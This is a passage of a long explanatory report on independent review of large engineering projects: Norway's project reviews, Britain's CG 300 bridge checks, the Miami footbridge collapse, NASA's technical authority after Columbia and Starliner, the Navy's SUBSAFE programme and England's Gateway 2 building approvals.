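IT projects are a reason not to give the review itself too much credit. Denmark has a council that reviews public IT projects, and the project budgets include a reserve based on each project's risks. Yet in Svejvig's draft figures, cost overruns on six large projects under this system averaged 80%, with a median of 26% and one overrun of 402%. Norway's 13 large IT projects exceeded their costs by only 2% on average, but they finished 29 months late, about as late as the Danish ones.

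### Costs that grow before the final review

Every overrun figure for Norway so far is measured from the budget that the Storting adopted, so it leaves out any cost growth before that point. Suppose the Cabinet chooses the invented road when its expected cost is 600 million kroner. By the second review the expected cost has risen to 1,000 million, and the Storting adopts a budget of 1,074 million. If the road then costs 1,050 million, it counts as a success, although it costs 75% more than the Cabinet expected when choosing it.

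Eliasson found that Swedish costs rose mainly during planning, and Norway has had the same problem. Hanssen describes rising costs in early planning as a challenge for the scheme. *Kostnadsestimering veg- og jernbaneprosjekter*, a working group's report on road and rail estimates, notes that relatively many projects end up costing more than their early estimates.

In 2017 the Finance Ministry tried to control this growth. The Cabinet now normally sets a P50 target when it chooses a solution or soon afterwards, and the project must log every significant change, the reason for it and who decided it. At the second review, the consultants and the Cabinet can compare the new estimate with the target and see where the difference came from. If the costs or benefits have changed greatly, the agency should reconsider whether the chosen solution still makes sense.

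Between the two reviews, the ministry that wants the project judges whether a change is large enough to take back to the Cabinet. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's rules are even looser for most road projects, which can become more expensive without going back to the Cabinet as long as the road authority finds savings on other roads and the basic solution stays the same. This keeps total spending under control, but the cost of a single road can still rise far above what it was when the Cabinet chose it.

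The Cabinet stops many more projects early than late. Hanssen found that 71 of the 128 proposals that went through the first review ended up rejected or on hold, compared with 29 of 237 projects at the second. That is a better record than in Sweden, where planners rarely drop a scheme. However, Hanssen's count does not separate rejected projects from postponed ones, and a project can stop for political or budgetary reasons unrelated to the review. The count also does not show how often the Cabinet sided with an agency when the consultants disagreed with it, which would be the most direct measure of the consultants' influence.

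Politicians in Norway and Sweden can still bypass the system for a project they favour, even if its costs exceed its benefits, according to *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*. The study also found that a project's benefits relative to its cost seem to carry more weight in Sweden, although Norway has the stricter procedure and a finance ministry that oversees it.

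## Independent checks of bridge designs in Britain and Florida

An error in a bridge's structural calculations can kill people. Around 1970, four large box-girder bridges, whose main beams are long hollow steel boxes, failed during construction: over the Yarra in Australia, at Milford Haven in Wales, at Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. Britain then held an official inquiry, chaired by Alec Merrison, after which the Ministry of Transport changed how it approved bridge designs.

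National Highways' standard CG 300, *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), describes the changes. The ministry continued to examine the criteria and methods behind a design but not the computations. It now required a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and the computations. For all but minor structures, it also introduced an earlier stage, approval in principle, which covered the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis.

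In Kerala, a single sanctioning engineer is supposed to be satisfied with a proposal in every respect. The British ministry divided the review between its own engineers, who judged the assumptions, and a separate checker, who judged the calculations. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main roads, has kept this division, and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland use the same standard. The details below come from the standard's February 2025 edition, which National Highways had replaced by April 2026.

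### Agreeing the assumptions before the design

Before starting the detailed design, the designer writes a statement of its basis, covering the type of structure, the standards that apply, the loads, the ground conditions and the method of analysis. The statement also records any assumptions about how the contractor will build the bridge that the design depends on. The checker agrees to the statement and signs it. The designer then sends it to the technical approval authority, the organisation that approves proposals on behalf of the road's owner.

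The authority can reject the statement or attach conditions. It considers whether the methods suit the structure, whether the designer knows enough about the ground, and whether inspectors will be able to reach the parts they need to see. It does not ask for calculations or detailed drawings and will not review any that the designer sends.

The designer and the checker both work from the agreed statement, so a mistake in it can end up in both sets of calculations. If it understates the weight of the lorries, for example, the two may agree on a beam that is too weak. The authority's engineers are a third group who can notice the mistake while correcting it still means changing only a few lines of text. A checker who later finds that the statement needs to change must report this to both the designer and the authority.

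Approval in principle lapses if construction has not started within three years. It also becomes invalid if the design deviates from the statement, in which case the designer and checker must sign a revised version and get the authority's agreement again. Designers who want to use a new technique can apply for a departure from the standards, a kind of waiver. They must explain the benefits and drawbacks and get the authority's agreement before the departure goes into the design.

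### Four categories of check

How separate the checker must be from the designer depends on the structure's category. The designer proposes one of four categories, and the authority agrees to it or picks another.

| Category | Typical structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 metres; low retaining walls | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Simple single spans of 5 metres or more but under 20 metres | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
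| 2 | Everything that does not fit another category | A team independent of the design team, possibly in the same organisation |
| 3 | Spans over 50 metres; novel designs; post-tensioned concrete; movable bridges | A team from a separate organisation, which the authority must accept |

Categories 0 and 1 have the same kind of checker, but only category 1 structures normally need approval in principle. Structures in both categories must follow the published standards without any departure. If a designer wants a departure for a small bridge, the authority reviews the bridge's category and typically raises it to 2.

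The category boundaries are flexible, and the authority is supposed to consider the consequences of a failure, the complexity of the design and the cost over the structure's life. A short, simple bridge can move up a category if its failure would be unusually serious. Temporary works, such as the scaffolding and props that hold up an unfinished bridge, normally belong in category 2 or 3 if they could affect a public road, even when the engineering is simple.

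This reserves checks by an outside firm, the most expensive kind, for the structures that need them most. The firm has to learn the design from scratch, which would be a waste of money for a three-metre culvert. A colleague of the designer can check a culvert against a standard engineers have used many times. On an unusual bridge, the same colleague might share the designer's mistaken idea of how the structure carries its load.

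### Repeating the analysis

CG 300 requires the checker to build separate models of the structure and analyse them without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer. An invented example shows why. A beam 20 metres long carries an even load along its length. The largest bending moment, a measure of how hard the load is trying to bend the beam, is

M = wL² ÷ 8

where w is the load per metre and L is the length. The designer takes the load as 20 kilonewtons per metre and gets 20 × 20² ÷ 8 = 1,000 kilonewton-metres. But the drawings show a thicker deck than the designer allowed for, and the true load is 30.

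A checker who goes through the designer's sheet will find that the sum is correct, but one who starts from the drawings will get 1,500 and will have to work out with the designer why their results differ.

The two teams may talk to make sure their results are comparable. This is sensible because two models of a complicated bridge rarely give identical answers, but it also allows an unsure checker to adjust a model until it matches the designer's. If the teams cannot settle a disagreement, they must tell the authority immediately. The checker may use the designer's method of analysis or a different one, and is responsible for the accuracy of any software. The teams' results can still agree if both make the same wrong assumption, as in the earlier arithmetic on second checks.

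The check also covers the step from calculation to drawing, because the drawing that reaches the site can show too few steel bars even when the calculation is correct.

### Certificates and the power to stop construction

When the design and check are complete, the designer and the checker each sign a certificate declaring that they have used professional skill and care. The team leader and a senior representative of the firm must both sign each certificate. Construction may not start until the authority has accepted the certificates. Neither Norway's consultants nor the outside panels of the US Army Corps of Engineers have this power to hold up construction.

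The designer and the checker, not the authority, remain responsible for the calculations after the authority accepts a certificate. Neither can excuse an error by pointing out that the authority approved the design.

Changes during construction that affect the structure go back through the same process. An independent examiner of the works must tell the authority about them, and the designer must add them to the agreed statement and revise the certificates. After construction, the contractor and the examiner certify that the structure matches the approved documents. The public may not use the structure, or enter places where their safety depends on it, until the authority accepts that certificate or an interim one.

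There appears to be no controlled estimate of how many collapses these checks have prevented. National Highways writes only that the procedure should make errors less likely. A reliable estimate would be hard to produce. All significant structures on these roads go through the procedure, so there is no unchecked group for comparison, and design codes and software have changed since the 1970s. Collapses are also rare. If one bridge in 5,000 would collapse without a check, and checking halved the risk, 10,000 unchecked bridges would have two collapses on average and 10,000 checked bridges would have one. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

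### A footbridge in Miami

On 15 March 2018, the unfinished main span of a footbridge in Miami fell onto the road below, killing one construction worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. A separate engineering firm had reviewed the design. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), that this review was inadequate and contributed to the collapse.

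Florida International University wanted the bridge to connect two parts of its campus across an eight-lane road. Its consultants' criteria for choosing a design strongly favoured innovation. The chosen design was a truss, a framework of straight members joined in triangles. Truss bridges usually have two parallel steel frameworks, whose members can resist both pulling and squeezing. This one had a single row of concrete members down the middle, joining the deck to a concrete canopy above. Concrete resists squeezing well but pulling badly, so the designers ran steel rods through many of the members to keep them compressed. The NTSB could find no other bridge with a similar design.

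The university hired MCM, a construction company, to design and build the bridge. MCM hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to design it, and in September 2016 FIGG hired another firm, Louis Berger, to check the design. The university required the reviewer to be prequalified under state rules and to have taken no part in the design, and it required the design-and-build side to pay for the review. Louis Berger was independent in that it was a separate firm, but its client was FIGG, whose work it was checking.

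The Florida Department of Transportation had delegated oversight of the project to the university, which called in the department when problems arose. When the plans moved the bridge's central support 11 feet north to leave room for a bus lane, the department did not ask for another independent review, because the structural design had not changed.

### What the reviewer left out

The NTSB found that Louis Berger was not qualified to do the review. The firm did not evaluate the nodes, where the truss members met the deck and the canopy, or consider the stages of construction. The reviewing engineer recognised that he should have examined both, but indicated that he had too little money and time. Reviewers had no specific guideline to include either.

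The stages mattered because the bridge had to stand in several conditions. Builders cast the main span beside the road, on temporary supports along its whole length. Two transporters then carried it to the site, holding it some way in from its ends. There it rested on a support at each end. The builders planned to join it later to a second span over a canal and to a tall central mast. A reviewer who analysed only the finished bridge would not have tested the span as it stood on 15 March.

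FIGG had made two errors at the northernmost node, the joint where the last diagonal and the last upright met the deck. It underestimated the force that the joint would have to resist and overestimated how much it could resist. Investigators recalculated the force after the collapse and found that it was nearly twice FIGG's figure.

Suppose a designer estimates the demand on a joint at 100 and its capacity at 120, an apparent margin of 20%. If the true demand is 190 and the true capacity is 100, the joint has little more than half the strength it needs. The demand error alone would have used up the margin, since 190 is well above 120. (These figures are invented, apart from the near-doubling of demand.)

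The deck had hardened before the builders poured the truss members on top of it, which left a joint between the two pieces of concrete. A rough surface helps such a joint resist sliding. FIGG's plans specified roughening elsewhere on the bridge but not between the truss members and the deck, although the state's standard specifications called for it at construction joints in general. After the collapse, investigators found that nobody had deliberately roughened the surface. The bridge also had no second path for the load if the joint failed, although FIGG believed it did.

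After the collapse, investigators recalculated the joint in the kind of separate analysis that CG 300 requires before construction. They knew where to look, but a reviewer who modelled every joint could also have compared a second figure with FIGG's. The investigators' figure differed from FIGG's by a factor of nearly two, which is too large to dismiss as a difference in modelling.

In Britain, the Miami footbridge would have been in category 3 on at least three grounds: its design was novel, its concrete was post-tensioned, and its main span of 174 feet (53 metres) was over the 50-metre limit. Category 3 requires a checker from a separate organisation. The Miami bridge had one, but no competent reviewer examined the whole structure.

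### Cracks in the last weeks

The bridge showed warning signs before it fell. On 24 February, workers removing the temporary supports in the casting yard heard a loud crack and found cracking at the northern joint. Bolton, Perez, which inspected the construction for the university, sent MCM reports about the bridge's cracks on 13 and 28 February and 13 March.

On 10 March, the builders moved the span into place over the road and released the steel rods in the last diagonal, which were needed only for the move. The cracks grew, and some became more than 40 times as wide as the limit of about 0.4 millimetres that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. On 12 March, MCM sent FIGG photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were large and worrying.

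FIGG replied the next morning that the cracks were not a safety issue, and repeated this to MCM and the state over the following two days. It proposed placing extra packing under the northern end and retightening the rods in the diagonal. A subcontractor responsible for the tightening urged MCM to have the designer analyse the bridge before any more work. MCM answered that the subcontractor had misunderstood, because FIGG had already confirmed that the bridge was safe.

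FIGG's lead engineer did not seek an independent review because he regarded the tightening as a return to the bridge's "pre-existing condition" rather than a change to the design. But the rods had been tight in the casting yard when workers heard the first loud crack. The joint had cracked further since, and the northern end now rested on separate stacks of packing instead of across its full width.

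Tightening the rods also pushed harder on the damaged joint. A sloping member under compression pushes down on the deck and along it. If it slopes at 30 degrees and carries a force of 100, it pushes down with a force of 100 × sin 30° = 50 and along the deck with 100 × cos 30° ≈ 87. The downward push helps to hold the joint together through friction. But even if friction could resist a force of 50, the other 37 would fall on the concrete and steel at the joint, and all these figures rise as the rods tighten. (The angle and the forces are illustrative.)

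On the morning of 15 March, the lead engineer inspected the cracks and then met the university, the state, the builder and the inspectors. According to the inspectors' minutes, he said the cracks looked more significant in person than in photographs. FIGG's minutes omit the remark and record that nobody at the meeting expressed concern about safety. The inspectors first learned of the plan to tighten the rods at that meeting, too late to bring in their specialist, so they sent one of their employees up to watch. The road, which carried about 60,000 vehicles a day, stayed open. The span fell at about 1:46 that afternoon, immediately after the tightening.

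The NTSB criticised the designer, the builder, the inspectors, the university and the state for failing to halt the work and close the road. The others had all relied on the technical judgement of the designer, which had made the original errors. An independent engineer reviewing the repair plan would have had reason to recalculate the joint, and the NTSB listed the failure to obtain such a review among the causes of the collapse.

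### Scope, competence and payment

The NTSB recommended that reviews of bridge designs include the nodes and the construction stages. It also asked for better guidance on calculating the loads on these joints and their strength, and on giving concrete bridges a second path for the load. It wanted Florida to supervise the construction of complex bridges more closely and to stress the need to close bridges and roads when cracking exceeds what sound engineering judgement would accept.

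Naming nodes and construction stages makes it harder for the next reviewer to leave them out, but a different novel structure could fail in a way that is not on the list. CG 300 has a broader requirement, "a comprehensive examination of all aspects of the design". That includes the nodes without naming them, though a reviewer short of time would still have to decide what to examine less closely. The British authority can reduce this risk at the start, because it asks how the structure will perform at each stage of construction and agrees the method of analysis.

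Someone has to verify that a reviewer is competent. In Florida, the university's terms required a prequalified reviewer, but the firm that did the review was not prequalified. In Britain, the authority must agree to the choice of checker for a category 3 bridge, based on the checker's experience, so the decision rests with engineers who do not gain from a cheap or quick check.

CG 300 does less to separate the checker from the designer commercially. The designer still proposes the checking firm, so the checker may depend on the designer for future work, unlike Norway's consultants, whose agreement is with the finance ministry. In Miami, the designer was the reviewer's client, and the review covered less than the reviewer thought it should. His statement is evidence that the budget and schedule limited the check, although he also had a reason to blame them for his own omissions.

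In the bridge's last days, British rules would also normally have required category 2 or 3 approval for repairs over an open road, including a check by a team independent of the repair's designers. Read literally, the ban on public access to places that depend on an uncertified structure would have kept traffic from passing under the span. These protections depend on someone reporting the work to the authority. An engineer who believed he was restoring the bridge to its earlier condition might not have reported it, but an examiner with a separate duty to do so could have.

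The university's terms also required the reviewer to sign and seal a letter certifying the final design, and the NTSB reproduced the certification letters in an appendix. From the signature alone, a client would have known which firm took responsibility for the check, but not that the firm had never analysed the joints.

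## Technical authority in NASA and the US Navy's submarine programme

A standard restrains designers only if they cannot set it aside. In NASA's space shuttle programme, the managers who had to launch on time also decided which technical requirements to waive for a flight. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that damaged the wing.

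### How foam strikes became routine

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the resulting breach and melted the aluminium structure until the wing failed, according to the Board's summary, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003).

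NASA's requirements for the shuttle prohibited shedding debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle, but its external tank shed foam. Over 22 years the orbiters kept landing safely with damage that technicians could repair, and managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

Safe landings were weak evidence that foam strikes were harmless. Even if every flight had a 1% chance of a fatal strike, the chance of completing the 112 flights before Columbia's last one without such a strike would have been 0.99¹¹², or about 32%.

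In October 2002, foam from the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter hit one of the booster rockets. At the review before the next launch, managers restated earlier assessments of foam loss, and nobody challenged the weak argument for flying. That mission landed safely, and the review before Columbia's flight did not discuss the October strike. The manager who chaired the mission's management team looked up the earlier reasoning only after foam had hit Columbia, and she called it "lousy", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

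NASA's record-keeping also hid the trend. Its problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies, so when managers decided a strike was unimportant, they also excluded it from the evidence about later ones.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Their analysis relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that hit the wing. The Board thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since managers should have asked for evidence that the shuttle was safe.

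### Requirements, waivers and money in one programme

The Shuttle Program held all authority over schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers (formal permissions to proceed without meeting a requirement). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this was not an effective system of checks and balances. A manager who insisted on fixing the foam would have had to delay flights they were responsible for, while NASA was under pressure to deliver a new section of the International Space Station.

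Waivers had become normal in the programme. Its list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these (about 77%) had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, and some parts of a spacecraft cannot have a backup, so the number alone does not prove recklessness. More worryingly, over 36% of the waivers (more than 1,160) had gone ten years without review. A committee had warned in 1988 that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting waivers and that the justifications seemed biased towards proving the design safe.

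NASA had a safety office at its headquarters, which signed the certificate of readiness before each flight. But the programme bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so it could decide how much checking to pay for. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process. He was responsible for an "independent" assessment that covered his own activities. Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, and in meetings the other side almost always knew more.

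After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential inquiry recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA and enough staff. NASA created the office but did not give its head direct authority, and safety staff continued to depend on the programmes and centres for funding. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but it had not changed by Columbia's final flight.

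### An authority that owns the requirements

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to move control of technical requirements from the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. This authority would write the standards and alone could grant waivers to them. It would also run the hazard reporting system, analyse risks across the whole shuttle, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

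The foam strikes show why the authority needed all these powers. If the programme could still classify a strike as routine, its managers would have had no reason to ask for a waiver, so control over waivers alone would have achieved little. With control over both classification and waivers, the authority could have required the programme either to stop the foam from coming off or to justify each flight on which it might.

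The Board separately proposed giving the safety office its own budget and command of the programme's entire safety organisation. Engineers in the technical authority would decide what the shuttle had to achieve, and safety staff would check whether the programme complied.

A task force had suggested a simpler arrangement in 2002. NASA, its contractor and an independent safety body would each hold one of three "keys" to a launch, so the safety body could stop any flight. The Board agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt preparations, but it did not consider this a perfect solution. A veto just before launch comes after the programme has spent most of the money, and the body holding it may know the hardware only through the programme's own analysis.

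The Board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that verifies rockets for the US Air Force, as an example of a better-informed reviewer. Its engineers follow a launch from the design requirements to the analysis after the flight, and it has its own laboratories. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this verification and 14.6% for commercial ones. However, these figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and differences in the rockets or their maturity could explain part of the gap.

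### The SUBSAFE programme

The US Navy offered a closer model. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing 129 people. Navy investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the submarine then lost power and could not empty its ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Two months after the accident, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme for certifying that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding. The programme limited how deep existing submarines could dive, and how they could manoeuvre, until each was independently recertified.

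SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to the hull, the systems exposed to sea pressure and the equipment that brings a flooding submarine back to the surface. It does not certify the weapons or ensure the safety of every other part of the submarine. The reactor comes under a separate organisation, Naval Reactors, which has its own technical authority.

Within that scope, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", a record of a measurement, test or inspection that someone else can verify. For a pipe joint that must keep seawater out, for example, the shipyard must be able to show that it used the right material and that the joint passed inspection. An engineer's confidence in the joint cannot replace missing records. The shuttle programme would have had difficulty meeting this standard, because many of its hazard reports relied on phrases such as "believed" and "based on experience from previous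 flights".

The Navy must certify a submarine before it goes to sea for trials. Afterwards, anyone who opens a certified system for repairs has to document the work and restore the certification. The Navy audits shipyards and other facilities to see whether they follow the process, and audits each submarine before certifying it. The certificate therefore covers both the design and the submarine as the shipyard built or repaired it.

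Authority is split between people with different duties:

| Role | Responsibility | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and delivery of the submarine | May choose only among technically acceptable solutions |
| Technical authority | Requirements and acceptable ways to meet them | Does not run the programme's budget or schedule |
| Safety and quality office | Verifying compliance, including by audit | Does not write the technical requirements |

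A programme manager can therefore choose the cheapest acceptable valve but not a cheaper, unacceptable one. To change a requirement for a particular submarine, the manager needs the agreement of both the technical authority and the office that verifies compliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted few such exceptions. It also noted that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure and that its assessments were deterministic, so a component either met a requirement or did not. Under such rules, a manager cannot argue that a breach is acceptable because an accident is unlikely.

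### Submarine losses before and after

The Navy counts 16 submarines, including Thresher, lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the more than 60 years since, it has lost only one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had not completed its SUBSAFE certification, and investigators have never agreed on why it sank.

At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in those 60 years. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, but much else changed besides SUBSAFE. The early losses include primitive submarines from the First World War and accidents in wartime, when the Navy had far more submarines at sea. Later crews had better training and equipment, and nuclear submarines replaced those that ran on diesel engines and batteries.

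Comparing SUBSAFE's record with the years just before it is fairer but leaves very few cases. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of the programme, the Navy lost three submarines. USS Cochino sank in 1949 after battery explosions and fire, and USS Stickleback sank in 1958 after colliding with a surface ship. Only Thresher sank in the kind of accident that SUBSAFE was mainly meant to prevent. Three losses in 18 years would imply about ten in the next 60, so losing only one is still a striking improvement. But a single flooding accident is not enough evidence to establish how many more there would have been without certification.

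### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

At first, NASA followed the Board's proposal fairly closely. By early 2005 it had made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. He delegated decisions about particular systems and engineering fields to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, who did not depend on the programmes for funding.

A new NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, took office that April, and by 2006 the agency had redesigned the system. Most engineering authority now ran through the field centres, whose engineering departments supply many of the people working on spacecraft. NASA also recognised separate authorities for safety and crew health. The redesign brought decisions closer to people with detailed knowledge. It also placed many of the engineers under the directors of centres that rely on the programmes for much of their work, although NASA's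 rules still require independent funding for the authority itself.

Under the present rules, an engineer can agree with a manager's decision, disagree but accept it, or lodge a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides set out the facts and their positions for the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. Accepting a safety risk also normally requires agreement from the relevant technical authorities and consent from those who will bear the risk, such as the crew.

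This procedure addresses a failure during the Columbia mission, when worried engineers emailed one another but their messages never reached the managers who were deciding what to do. But it is weaker than the power to withhold approval that the Board proposed. NASA prefers to resolve a dispute before anyone acts, but a programme manager may proceed at risk during an appeal after informing the next level of the programme and the technical authority. The British rules for bridges are stricter, because construction has to wait for approval.

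### The Starliner decision

In June 2024 two NASA astronauts flew to the space station on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing had designed and built under a fixed-price contract. Five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters failed during the approach, and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked safely. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in it.

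Boeing and NASA spent weeks on tests and analysis without fully explaining the failures. Inverse's *Inside Tension Between NASA, Boeing Over Starliner’s Return* (2024) quoted the NASA manager responsible for the programme as saying, after a meeting in August, "The teams were very split". NASA announced that it would make the final decision at an agency-level review. The technical authorities routinely take part in such reviews.

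That review took place on 24 August. The engineering, safety and medical authorities all recommended bringing the capsule back empty, as did the programmes, the astronauts' flight operations directorate and the directors of four field centres. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, told SpacePolicyOnline that he had expected more disagreement (*NASA*, 2024). The astronauts stayed on the station and returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

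The decision was a clear improvement on the handling of Columbia. Senior managers asked the technical authorities for their position and did not treat uncertainty about the thrusters as a reason to assume the capsule was safe. Their caution proved reasonable. Another thruster failed during Starliner's uncrewed descent and left that part of the system unable to tolerate another fault, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026).

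But the vote did not test whether a technical authority could overrule a programme, because the programmes had reached the same conclusion. A unanimous vote also does not show who had persuaded whom in the preceding weeks.

NASA's own investigators, whose report was released in February 2026, were much more critical of how the agency got there. According to Michigan Public (2026), they considered the mission "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety" but its leadership "overly risk-tolerant". They found that the roles of Boeing and two NASA programmes overlapped and that authority over decisions was unclear. Engineers outside the programme that managed Starliner felt excluded, while those inside it felt overwhelmed by outside advice. Staff saw leaders as dismissive of dissent, which is a serious problem for a procedure that relies on people speaking up.

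NASA and Boeing had also failed to enforce a design requirement long before the August vote. According to SpaceQ's summary of the findings, Starliner was supposed to be able to leave orbit even after two faults in its propulsion system. Its design had never met that requirement, but NASA and Boeing noticed only years later, while preparing for the crewed launch.

A week after NASA released its investigation, the agency's outside safety panel published its report for 2025. The panel called for technical authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure, with consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel also found that fixed-price contracts for spacecraft still under development had blurred responsibilities and reduced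 NASA's technical oversight.

NASA said the panel had also asked it to declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly. With Starliner, as with the foam, the classification of an event affected who had power over it. Declaring a mishap or serious close call would have given the safety office responsibility for the investigation. Without a declaration, panel member Precourt said, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and could make the decision.

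### Knowledge and delay

Like any independent reviewer, an authority outside the programme may know the hardware less well than the people inside it. It can also slow work down, because a manager has to persuade another organisation before departing from a requirement, even when the departure is harmless. The complaint from Starliner's managers about too much outside advice suggests that this is a real drawback.

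The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed a technical authority that would keep the hazard analyses and study trends itself, so that its engineers would learn the system by doing technical work on it rather than just reading the programme's documents. The Board criticised NASA for separating safety engineering from mainstream engineering, leaving it too weak to influence designs. It also pointed to Naval Reactors, whose director serves for at least eight years and whose headquarters staff rotate through jobs in the field. Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, which helps later engineers judge whether an exception would be dangerous.

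The Navy also limits delay by restricting SUBSAFE to preventing flooding and recovering from it. Programme managers can make many other decisions themselves, and they know the requirements from the start of the design. Because the technical authority and the programme managers work within the same naval organisation, they can discuss a problem early without giving the managers power to settle it. Some delay is intentional, because a submarine should wait if the shipyard cannot prove that a joint will hold.

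NASA's experience suggests that the form of a contract can limit what a reviewer knows more than a separate reporting line does. In the 1990s the agency transferred much of the shuttle's routine work to a single contractor, cut mandatory inspections by more than half and lost experienced engineers. Its safety panel reviewed the change in 1996 and found no unacceptable new risk, but three years later a second team reported that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. Starliner's investigators likewise blamed a "hands-off" contract for limiting what NASA knew about the capsule. Cuts in 2025 made the problem harder to fix. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that they would reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960.

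## Approval before construction of tall buildings in England

Until October 2023, developers in England could choose who checked their tower blocks against the building regulations, which set minimum standards in areas including structure and fire safety. They could use the local council or hire an approved inspector, a private firm licensed to do the same job. An inspector who turned down too many designs risked losing the next contract to a competitor. Builders could also start work before anyone had approved the plans.

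In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, to review the building regulations, and her 2018 report recommended that developers of high-rise housing should no longer be able to choose their own regulator. A public inquiry into the fire also criticised the conflict of interest in this arrangement. In a debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), the chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee summarised the inquiry's findings, saying that the industry had often been able to choose its regulator, which created a commercial incentive not to regulate too strongly.

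The council's own building control department had checked Grenfell Tower's refurbishment, so private inspectors cannot explain the fire. But councils competed with private firms for this work, which gave them a reason to keep applicants happy too.

More evidence about private inspectors emerged when the new Building Safety Regulator began examining their competence. One firm, AIS Building Control, collapsed in May 2024 and another failed to register, which left the regulator with 50 unfinished tall buildings. The regulator's written evidence to the Lords committee described a newly completed building where a fire brigade engineer found multiple failures in the fire safety systems just before residents were due to move in. These buildings belonged to clients of failing firms, so they may have been worse than most.

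### How Gateway 2 works

Since 1 October 2023, developers of "higher-risk" buildings have needed approval from the Building Safety Regulator before construction, at a stage called Gateway 2. According to the Building Safety Regulator (2025), a higher-risk building has at least seven storeys or is at least 18 metres high, and contains two or more homes or is a hospital or care home. Gateway 1 is advice on fire safety at the planning stage, and Gateway 3 is a check of the finished work that a new building must pass before residents can move in.

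Applicants submit full plans and evidence that the design meets the regulations. They must also show that they will appoint competent people and that the main designer and contractor can manage the work. The regulator's staff first check that the application is complete, a step called validation. A team then assesses the design. The team typically includes a building inspector and a fire safety specialist, and usually a structural engineer.

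The inspectors come from councils and private firms, and many probably oversaw tall buildings under the old system. The reform therefore kept much of the expertise but changed who selects the reviewer. Applicants still pay fees, but they cannot switch to a more lenient reviewer.

The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. If it refuses, the applicant can ask for an internal review and appeal to a tribunal. If the regulator misses its deadline, construction still has to wait, which protects the regulator's review but means the applicant bears the burden of the delay. The US Army Corps of Engineers' outside panels, by contrast, can lose their influence if they report late.

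The design can change after approval, but the builder must assess the consequences of every change and make sure the building will still comply. The builder records minor changes in a log, notifies the regulator of more significant ones before doing the work, and needs the regulator's approval for major ones, such as an extra storey.

Gateway 2 also covers the refurbishment of existing flats. Britain's rules for bridges set a simpler check for simple structures, but people renovating a flat in a tower have had to apply to the same regulator as developers of new towers. The Lords committee complained that this made scarce specialists spend time on minor work.

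### Refusals and waiting times

The regulator's published approval rate has risen sharply, but it now leaves out applications that are incomplete or that the applicant withdraws. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data September to December 2025* (2025) did count them. For 2026, the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026) and FIS (2026), another trade body, reported enough of the regulator's figures to calculate both rates:

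| Twelve-week period | Cases closed | Invalid or withdrawn | Refused | Approved | Approval rate without invalid or withdrawn cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2025 | 727 | 49% | 17% | 34% | 67% |
| February–May 2026 | 621 | 48% | 15% | 37% | 71% |
| May–August 2026 | 640 | 47% | 10% | 44% | 82% |

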